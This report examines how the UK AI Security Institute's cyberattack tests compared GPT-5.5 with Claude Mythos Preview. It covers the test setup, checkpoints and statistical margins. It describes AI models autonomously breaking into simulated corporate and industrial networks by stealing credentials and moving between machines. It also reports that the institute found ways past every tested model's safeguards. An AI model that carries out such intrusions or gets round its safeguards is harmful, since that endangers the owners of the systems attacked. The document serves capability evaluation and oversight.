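# GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests: how equal were they?

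## What are the two models, and how does the institute test them?

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, program and operate a computer. The American AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Much of the public evidence of how good they are comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In mid-April the institute called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models, and on 30 April it reported that GPT-5.5 performs at a similar level. The meaning of "similar" depends on what the institute measured and which version of each model it had.

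### The institute

The British government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By its own account, in mid-2026 it was a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. No other government agency that regularly tests such models has more money, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Besides hacking, the institute tests models on chemistry and biology, and tests how easily a user can get round their safeguards. It had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

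The institute often tests models before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. It cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Both companies cooperated in the spring of 2026, but by September the arrangement looked less secure. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was finished, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute also disclosed that no organisation outside the US had access to a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. Ministers announced in October that testing of the latest models had resumed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from an inquiry by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and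 Trade Committee, still listed the missing legal power as one of ten gaps in British AI regulation.

### The two models

Both models are general-purpose, not specialised hacking tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the announcement, describes Mythos Preview as a general model with large gains in software engineering, reasoning and research assistance. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, largely because of its hacking skills. Instead, a programme called Project Glasswing gave access to selected partners that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

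GPT-5.5 is also a general model, meant for coding, online research, documents and spreadsheets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public with extra blocks on the riskiest hacking requests. On the day of the institute's second report, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the two models were comparable but that people could use GPT-5.5 right away, unlike Mythos Preview.

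The sixteen days between the two launches are a poor guide to how far apart the models were in development. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model publicly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, so OpenAI already had something close to its finished model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

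The institute's results for GPT-5.5 also came out in two stages. OpenAI summarised them in its system card on 23 April, and the institute published its own report a week later, on 30 April. Some accounts seem to date the findings later because press coverage ran into May. For example, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) appeared on 5 May, but the "Thursday" it mentions is 30 April.

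### Capture-the-flag tasks

The institute uses two kinds of hacking test. The smaller kind is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained exercise that human hackers also play as a sport. Ghanem (2025), a researcher at the institute, explains the setup in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The model connects to a server that has a security weakness and contains a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The model can read the flag only by finding and exploiting the weakness. A computer then checks whether the model has submitted the right string.

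Automatic marking is useful because the institute often has only a short time with an unreleased model. It is also crude, since a model that fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress. Players in public competitions also post their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training. The institute adapted some public tasks but also commissioned its own.

In April 2026 the suite held 95 tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute sorts them into four difficulty levels by the experience a person would need, and a footnote in the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the definitions:

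- Technical non-expert: a technical background, but little experience of cybersecurity.
- Apprentice: roughly one to three years in cybersecurity.
- Practitioner: three to ten years.
- Expert: ten years or more.

Expert tasks are a minority, making up only eight of the 70 tasks in the subset that the institute keeps for comparisons with older models. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have to be compared at the expert level, because by February 2026 every leading model could already solve all of the basic tasks.

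The suite covers finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking badly implemented cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The institute built the advanced tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. In some of these tasks, the model has to turn known memory flaws of several kinds into working attacks. In others, it has to unpack malware whose makers have disguised its code.

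Each task also has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed real people on a little over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The longest estimate is 12 hours.

### Budgets and scores

A model working on such a task runs a command, reads the result, thinks, and tries something else. This could go on for a very long time, so the institute sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model may process in one attempt. The main budget is 50 million tokens for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for the larger simulations.

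In a study of its own tests, the AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens, the cap it uses for comparisons with older models, to 50 million is a little over four doublings. The institute reported in a later post that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. A small budget would have made those tasks seem beyond the models' ability.

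A comparison between two models therefore needs the same token budget for both, and OpenAI reports the same two limits for GPT-5.5 that the institute used for Mythos Preview. In both cases performance was still improving when the tokens ran out, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

Each model gets several attempts at each task, and there are two common ways to turn the attempts into a score. Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in five attempts. Take two invented models, A and B, with four tasks and five attempts at each:

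| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Task 2 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Task 3 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Task 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pass@1 | 45% | 45% |
| Pass@5 | 75% | 50% |

Both models succeed in 9 of their 20 attempts, so their pass@1 is identical. But A solves three of the four tasks at least once and B only two, so they are well apart on pass@5. Pass@5 matters more for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while pass@1 matters more for one whose first failure would set off an alarm. Retrying is cheap, since the institute's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

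### Cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill, or a few, in isolation. According to Ghanem, the typical task runs on Linux, the operating system of most servers, while office networks are full of Windows machines. It involves a handful of computers at most, all visible to each other, with few false trails. Ghanem adds that much of a real intrusion is dull exploration of a large network, with dead ends and doubling back, and that competitions aren't designed around this.

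The institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Its engineers run many virtual computers on powerful servers, which lets them mix operating systems and put firewalls between parts of the network. They can also make the contents of the machines fit together, so that a document on one contains information about another. In April 2026 the institute reported results from two ranges.

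The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 computers, divided into four subnets, sections that are partly closed off from each other. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network but no passwords or other credentials for logging in. It has to explore the network, find weaknesses, steal credentials, use them to move from machine to machine, and finally reach a protected database. A model gets ten attempts, and the institute records how many reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. The average is a less crude measure than the flags, because a run that stalls at step 20 counts for more than one that stalls at step 5.

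Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but no model had completed it by the end of April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part. Since neither model reached the industrial equipment, these results aren't evidence of how well either could attack it.

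### Which version of a model

As developers train a model, they save copies called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). A later checkpoint can be stronger than an earlier one with the same model name. Pre-release testers get whichever checkpoint the developer provides.

The institute received what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint of GPT-5.5, so it tested something very close to the public model. It is less clear which version of Mythos Preview it tested. Anthropic writes that outside partners assessed the hacking ability of "an early snapshot". It does not name the partners, but it describes a simulated corporate network that no other model had completed and an industrial range that Mythos Preview failed to complete, which fits the institute's two ranges well. (Anthropic estimates that the corporate attack would take an expert "over 10 hours", while the institute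 estimates 20.) If this was the institute's test, the April comparison was between a nearly final GPT-5.5 and a Mythos Preview that was still in development.

OpenAI also supplied a second checkpoint that refuses fewer requests. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines to attack a server fails the task even if it was capable of the attack. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in biology, frequent refusals limited what it could conclude from one of its tests. The US government's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the launch version for their exploratory hacking tests and switched to the other checkpoint whenever that version refused.

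Although nobody can buy the version with reduced refusals, it is a fair stand-in for what a determined attacker might end up with, because refusals can be broken. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, and the answers it then extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing models both with and without their safeguards. It also notes that developers often train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, so an unrestricted version may not exist until someone makes a "helpful-only" model specially for the test.

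### What the first report left open

When the AI Security Institute published its findings on Mythos Preview in mid-April, the model had outperformed all the others. The institute could not tell from this result alone whether Anthropic had pulled ahead of its competitors or the whole frontier had moved and Anthropic's model was just the first to reach the new level. The runner-up on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, which might suggest that Anthropic had an advantage. But the institute also wrote that hacking performance had already been improving rapidly across the field, and it thought more models with these capabilities were likely to follow.

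## Where did the results match in April 2026, and how firm is the match?

By 30 April, GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, so Anthropic no longer led the tests alone. The table gives the results as reported by The Decoder and by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also includes GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to the public.

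| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, average success (pass@1) | 71.4% | 68.6% | 52.4% | 48.6% |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones, average steps (of 32) | about 22 | about 22 | 16 at most | – |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | not completed | not completed | not completed |

GPT-5.4's range results come from the mid-April post in which the AI Security Institute first reported on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 came second in those results with an average of 16 steps, so GPT-5.4 can't have averaged more.

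GPT-5.5 was 2.8 percentage points ahead of Mythos Preview on the expert tasks and one complete run behind on The Last Ones. The institute considered the gap on the tasks to be within the margin of error. It wrote that GPT-5.5 had reached "a similar level of performance on our cyber evaluations". Ars Technica repeated the phrase, and Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reprinted it. The reprinted passage swaps the range results, giving GPT-5.5 three complete runs and Mythos Preview two. Axios and The Decoder both report them as in the table, and the institute had reported three for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier.

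The expert tasks leave some room for a difference between the models to show, unlike the level below, where GPT-5.5 succeeded 99% of the time. In one especially difficult task, the model had to build its own disassembler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable instructions. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73.

The results match most closely in average progress on The Last Ones. *How good is Mythos?*, an early May analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, calls GPT-5.5 "almost exactly tied" with Mythos Preview there. Each model averaged about 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 steps in total. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its steps, leaving an average of nearly 18 for each of the other seven. GPT-5.5's two complete runs account for 64, leaving an average of between 19 and 20 for each of the other eight. GPT-5.5 may therefore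 have got slightly further when it failed, but the difference is small and GPT-5.5's average was read from a chart.

Cooling Tower is much weaker evidence of a match. Both models got stuck in its ordinary IT sections, but the institute did not report their partial progress in detail, so one could have got much further than the other.

All these results compare the models at equal token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute, argues that testers should report how a score changes with the budget, not just one number. All ten models in its capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million tokens, though GPT-5.5 was not among them. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored so closely that their order could change at a larger budget. It could also change if the models were compared at equal cost instead of equal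 tokens, because *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 is four to five times cheaper per token.

### The order changed with the date

The 30 April figures weren't the first for either model, and the earlier ones put Mythos Preview ahead.

| Reported | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April, by the institute | – | 73% | – | 3 of 10 |
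| 23 April, by OpenAI | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 | – |
| 30 April, by the institute | 71.4% | 68.6% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 13 May, by the institute | – | – | 3 of 10 | newer version |

In the results available on 23 April, Mythos Preview led by about six points on the tasks and by two runs on the range. A week later, GPT-5.5 led on the tasks. By 13 May, it had also matched Mythos Preview's original three runs on the range, but by then the institute had tested a newer and stronger version of Mythos Preview.

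There was already a case on 23 April for ranking GPT-5.5 first. According to OpenAI, the institute judged it the strongest model overall on the capture-the-flag tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. On the expert tasks, it had the highest pass@5 of any model the institute had tested, 90.5%, but the second-highest pass@1. OpenAI does not name the model with the highest pass@1, but Mythos Preview's score of 73% is consistent with it being that model.

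Commentators in the week of the release had only these early figures. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as the most capable model on individual tasks and "similarly capable (if slightly worse)" at carrying out a cyberattack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, saw a larger gap. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.5 was very good at any isolated, well-specified task but couldn't plan and combine steps as Mythos Preview could. The main evidence for this was OpenAI's own test on real software, but GPT-5.5's one complete run, compared with Mythos Preview's three, also seemed to support it.

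Why did the figures change? OpenAI's system card, the press reports of 30 April and the institute's post of 13 May give no reason. The institute's page on Mythos Preview still showed 73% in July. There are several possible explanations, none of them confirmed:

- **A different version of GPT-5.5.** OpenAI supplied two, and the one that refuses fewer requests might well score higher. This would not explain why Mythos Preview's score fell.
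- **Different tasks or marking.** The institute does not always use the same set: it had 95 tasks in April, while McFadyen and colleagues used 71. But GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on both 23 and 30 April, which counts against a change that affected every model.
- **New runs.** GPT-5.5's complete runs went from one to two to three, always out of ten. The institute must have replaced some runs, marked them differently or started again with a fresh ten. Replacing runs can be innocent. In their tests on other subjects, McFadyen and colleagues repeated every attempt in which a single call to the model had hit a 90-minute limit.

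New runs would also bring new luck, and with tests this small, luck alone could have moved the scores this much.

### How wide is the margin on the expert tasks?

Neither the institute nor OpenAI published the calculations from here on. They are this text's own, and they start from the published percentages.

The number of expert tasks follows from OpenAI's figures. GPT-5.5's pass@5 of 90.5% fits 19 of 21 tasks, and GPT-5.4's 71.4% fits 15 of 21. The same percentages could also come from 38 and 30 of 42, but OpenAI's margins of error rule that out. For a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin is

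1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

With 21 tasks, this gives margins of ±12.9 points for GPT-5.5 and ±19.8 for GPT-5.4, the same as in the system card. With 42 tasks, GPT-5.5's margin would be ±9.0 points.

Five attempts at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts. All four scores from 30 April correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, a further sign that the count is right:

| Model | Expert tasks, 30 April | Successes in 105 attempts (own calculation) |
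|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successes, 75 to 72. The earlier scores work out at 70 successes for GPT-5.5 and 77 for Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5's total later rose by five and Mythos Preview's fell by five. Each task was attempted five times, so a different outcome on a single task for each model would be enough to reverse the order.

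OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's original pass@1 as 66.7% ± 15.9, a 95% interval from about 51% to 83%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. The true value here is the success rate GPT-5.5 would have over a very large number of similar expert tasks. Both of Mythos Preview's scores are well inside the interval, and GPT-5.4's 52.4% is just inside it.

The margin is wider than the roughly ±9 points that 105 independent attempts would give, because a model's attempts at the same task often have the same result. A fifth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than an attempt at a new one. GPT-5.5's 105 attempts provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

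If Mythos Preview's score is about as uncertain as GPT-5.5's, and the two sets of results are unrelated, the margin of error on the 2.8-point gap would be about ±22 points. GPT-5.5 could then be anywhere from 25 points better than Mythos Preview on expert tasks in general to 20 points worse.

This overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the institute picked unusually hard ones, both scores would fall, so the gap between them would change less. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the margin would shrink to about ±16 points. A proper calculation would compare the models task by task, which can't be done from the averages alone.

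The uncertainty comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from luck in the attempts, and the published margins allow us to roughly separate the two. If the institute ran GPT-5.5 again on the same 21 tasks, luck alone would give a margin of about ±6 points. Two runs could therefore easily differ by 4.8 points, the difference between GPT-5.5's 23 April and 30 April scores. Mythos Preview's score fell by about the same amount. Repeating the tests could explain both changes, but this doesn't show that the institute repeated them.

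The early figures also suggested that the two models had different strengths. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between a model's reach, which is how many tasks it can solve at all, and its reliability, which is how often it succeeds on those tasks. They count a task as within reach only if the model solves it at least twice in five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. On 23 April, GPT-5.5 seemed to have more reach and Mythos Preview more reliability. GPT-5.5 had 70 successes across 19 tasks, an average of 3.7 per five attempts. Mythos Preview had 77 successes across at most 19 tasks, an average of at least 4.1.

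Most of this contrast disappears in the 30 April totals. If the number of tasks solved stayed the same, GPT-5.5 averaged 3.9 successes per solved task and Mythos Preview averaged at least 3.8.

### Two complete runs against three

The uncertainty is larger still on The Last Ones, where each model had only ten runs. Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare such small counts. It takes the total as given, here five complete runs out of 20, and assumes that both models are equally likely to complete a run. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would divide the five at least as unevenly as in the actual result. The actual split was two and three, the most even one possible, so the two-sided p-value is 1.0.

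Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Even the earlier count of one run against three had a p-value of 0.58, far above that threshold. That count gave little support to Mowshowitz's view that there was a gap in planning, but it couldn't refute his view either.

A test this small would often miss even large differences, so a p-value of 1.0 does not show that the models are equal. GPT-5.5 completed two runs, and Mythos Preview would have needed to complete eight for the difference to be significant. If GPT-5.5's true completion rate were 20% and Mythos Preview's were 60%, ten runs each would produce a significant difference only about one time in four. Even if Mythos Preview's true rate were 80%, the test would miss the difference more than a third of the time.

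The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates is wide, ranging from Mythos Preview being 44 percentage points better to GPT-5.5 being 26 percentage points better.

To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, testers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would still count as equal, then do enough runs to rule out anything larger. If they accept a difference of up to ten percentage points and both models have a true completion rate of 25%, they would need about 320 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference.

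*How good is Mythos?* acknowledges "very wide uncertainty" in the run counts but concludes that the models are clearly tied on all of the institute's tests. That is a fair description of the scores, but ten runs per model are too few to support the same claim about the models' underlying abilities. The institute's word "similar" is safer because it refers to performance on these tests.

One complete run is enough to show that a model can carry out the whole attack, at least on this network. The institute drew similar conclusions about both models. It thought Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, and said GPT-5.5's result "may" indicate the same. The institute used that word when GPT-5.5 had one complete run.

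An attacker who can retry may succeed even at the lower rate. With five independent tries, a model that completes 20% of its runs has a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 83% for a model that completes 30%.

### The lead over GPT-5.4

Both models also scored well above GPT-5.4, though the evidence from the expert tasks is mixed. On those 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and GPT-5.4 succeeded 55 times. That is a lead of 19 percentage points, with a margin of only about ±8 points for luck in the attempts, so GPT-5.5 was almost certainly better at these particular tasks.

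It is less clear that GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 would hold on a different set of expert tasks. GPT-5.5's original interval included GPT-5.4's score, and the pass@5 results, in which GPT-5.5 solved 19 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 15, don't settle the question. In the case most favourable to GPT-5.5, it solved the same 15 tasks plus four more. If the models were equally good, all four of those tasks would favour the same model one time in eight (p = 0.125).

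The range adds a different kind of evidence. Before Mythos Preview, the institute had made 40 runs on The Last Ones with the full budget of 100 million tokens: ten each with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and five each with four older models. None of these runs was complete. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then completed five of 20. Fisher's test gives different results depending on which of the earlier runs count:

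| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together, compared with | Complete runs | Two-sided p-value (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 against 0 of 10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 5 of 20 against 0 of 20 | 0.047 |
| All six earlier models | 5 of 20 against 0 of 40 | 0.003 |

GPT-5.4's ten failed runs aren't enough by themselves to show that the newer models are better. A model that completes a quarter of its runs would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Including all six earlier models gives a much smaller p-value, but that comparison makes the newer models look better than it should, because some of the earlier models were much weaker than GPT-5.4.

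The comparison with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is probably the fairest. Its result is only just significant, and that depends on which count for GPT-5.5 is right. The p-value would be 0.11 with the one complete run that OpenAI reported, and 0.02 with the three that the AI Security Institute reported in May.

The two newer models also completed more steps on average. Both averaged about 22 of the 32 steps, at least six more than GPT-5.4. A formal test would need the result of every run, but a gap of six steps is hard to explain by one or two lucky finishes. Older models could still get far in a single run, though. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in its best run.

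The Last Ones is a single network, so these results can't show how the models would compare on other networks. But it tests long attacks, while the expert tasks test separate skills, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.4 on both. This makes their lead more convincing than the task scores alone would.

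## What changed when a newer version of Mythos Preview was tested?

On 13 May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier checkpoint. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had now completed The Last Ones three times.

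| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The zeros for Cooling Tower come from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On these counts, GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview, and the newer checkpoint was three runs ahead of both on each range.

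In April, neither model had reached the industrial equipment in Cooling Tower. A complete run reaches the end of the attack, so the newer checkpoint must have dealt with that equipment. But the institute did not publish the average number of steps completed, so it is unclear how far the seven failed runs got. Epoch AI therefore left the result out of its index of hacking ability.

The institute published no new expert-task score for the newer checkpoint in May. The 68.6% from 30 April therefore describes the earlier checkpoint only.

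### Which GPT-5.5 did the institute run?

The institute calls OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 throughout its text. However, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reprints the institute's chart for The Last Ones with a caption that names "GPT-5.5-Cyber", a different variant. The article uses the name "GPT-5.5" under another of the institute's charts, so the longer name is less likely to be a slip, and The Decoder may have taken it from the chart itself.

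On 7 May, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack for a published software flaw. For verified defenders, GPT-5.5 will write the attack and try it out in their own test setup, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live target.

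The variants therefore differ mostly in how many requests they refuse. OpenAI wrote that the first preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT-5.5" and did not expect it to do better on every test. The institute already had a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer requests, so switching to GPT-5.5-Cyber would probably have changed the results little. But if the institute did switch, the three complete runs came from a model the public can't use, and the latest count for GPT-5.5 is still two complete runs out of ten.

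### Which Mythos Preview did Anthropic's partners have?

The institute wrote that it had received access to the "newer checkpoint" after its April post. The checkpoint does not seem to have been new to the companies in Project Glasswing, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that Anthropic improved the model between April and May.

Logan Graham, who leads Glasswing at Anthropic, wrote that the institute had tested "the model we shipped at the launch of Project Glasswing", a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from an "April" version that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. The Decoder also reports that the partners had the newer checkpoint, but gives no date.

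These accounts may all come from Anthropic, the only party that knows first-hand what it shipped. But they are consistent with the institute calling its first round "pre-deployment testing" and with Anthropic's system card, which said outside testers had worked with an early snapshot.

If Graham is right, partners already had the stronger version when the institute published its first results in mid-April. The 30 April results would then show that the GPT-5.5 anyone could buy matched a weaker Mythos Preview than the one in use. Commentators who concluded that OpenAI was now selling the equal of Anthropic's restricted model would have been relying on results from that weaker version. The stronger version would also have existed at least sixteen days before GPT-5.5 went on sale, so Anthropic would not have built it in response.

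Both versions were called Mythos Preview, which made the change easy to miss. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, cites the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges, but does not mention that the institute had reported an earlier version failing one of them a month before. The institute did point out that its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even when no new model comes out. Mowshowitz expects that more improvement of this kind happens out of public view.

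### Is the new gap any firmer than the old match?

There were too few April scores to show that the models were equal, and the May scores need the same scrutiny before they are treated as proof that one was ahead. The institute published no significance test, so the figures below were calculated for this report, using Fisher's exact test and the same type of interval as for the April runs.

| Newer checkpoint against GPT-5.5 | Complete runs | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval for the newer checkpoint's lead |
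|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 | 0.37 | −12 to +60 points |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 0.21 | −4 to +60 points |
| Both ranges | 9 of 20 against 3 of 20 | 0.07 | – |

Neither range alone shows a statistically significant difference between the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed three runs of The Last Ones, and the newer checkpoint would have needed to complete nine for the difference to be significant. On Cooling Tower, where GPT-5.5 completed none, it would have needed five.

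The last row combines the two ranges, holding the number of complete runs on each fixed. Chance alone would put either model at least six runs ahead in total about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but above the usual 5% threshold.

The significance of the combined result also depends on one run out of 40. If GPT-5.5's count on The Last Ones had stayed at two, as it was on 30 April, the p-value would be 0.03 and the lead would count as significant. The run that raised the count might belong to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

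GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint have identical counts, so comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview gives the same p-values. The range results alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better than the earlier one either. On Cooling Tower, the evidence is stronger if we combine GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint. The newer checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the other two succeeded in none of 20 (p = 0.03). This is fair evidence that the newer checkpoint could do something that the April models could hardly do, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-5.5 in particular, because half of the 20 failures were the earlier checkpoint's.

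More runs would have helped a lot. If the true completion rates on The Last Ones are 60% and 30%, testers would need nearly 50 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result. Showing that two models are equal to within ten points would take about 320, because ruling out a small difference requires more runs than detecting a large one.

The newer checkpoint was probably ahead of GPT-5.5 on long attacks. It had more complete runs on both ranges, and a later checkpoint of a model is often stronger than an earlier one. But these runs alone don't establish that it was ahead, and the AI Security Institute did not use the counts to rank the models. In July, the institute still named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together as the source of some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

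### Time horizons and the six longest tasks

The May post also compared the models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a stated reliability, here 80%. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. The institute estimates the time horizon from the models' results on its capture-the-flag tasks and from estimates of how long those tasks take human experts.

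The institute gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes. The 16 minutes are the expert's working time, not the model's. The figure applies only to tasks similar to the institute's own, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly but easily do others that take people hours.

To measure time horizons, the institute uses its lower cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple agent scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and reads the results. Both choices lower the scores. The institute uses the cap because, without it, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

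Even with the cap, the suite was nearly too easy. Six of its tasks would take an expert eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap. Graham also credits Mythos Preview's result to the version that the partners had, though the institute did not say which checkpoint it used for the time horizons.

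One task out of six is too little evidence to rank the models. Mythos Preview did need fewer tokens on that task, which helps an attacker whose main limit is tokens. But money may be a tighter limit, and at the price difference reported in *How good is Mythos?*, 2.5 million Mythos Preview tokens cost as much as 10 to 12.5 million GPT-5.5 tokens. The institute did not report whether GPT-5.5 could solve the sixth task with that many tokens.

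The near-perfect scores also explain why the institute could not say how long the models' time horizons are. To locate the 80% point, testers need tasks long enough for a model to start failing. Suppose two models both succeed 99% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but one drops to 80% on tasks that take an expert a full day and the other on tasks that take ten days. Their time horizons differ by a factor of ten. Yet if each makes 30 attempts at 12-hour tasks, each has about a 74% chance of a perfect score, and testers can't distinguish the two models without longer tasks.

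The same problem makes the upper error bars very large for both models. To estimate the uncertainty, the institute drew 1,000 random samples from its tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the time horizon for each. A sample with almost no failures doesn't show where the 80% point lies, so the estimate can land almost anywhere above the longest task.

The lower end is less certain than six perfect results might suggest. A model that could solve only 80% of all hacking tasks of this length, and always failed at the rest, would still solve six out of six randomly chosen ones about 26% of the time. The time estimates for these tasks are also uncertain, because the institute had timed people on only a few of them. A larger set of long tasks could move either model's time horizon up or down.

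METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, also came up against the limit of what its tests could measure. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considered 16 hours to be near the top of its measurable range. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that such a limit exists only because testers accept so much failure, and that the models would come nowhere near it if they had to be 95% reliable.

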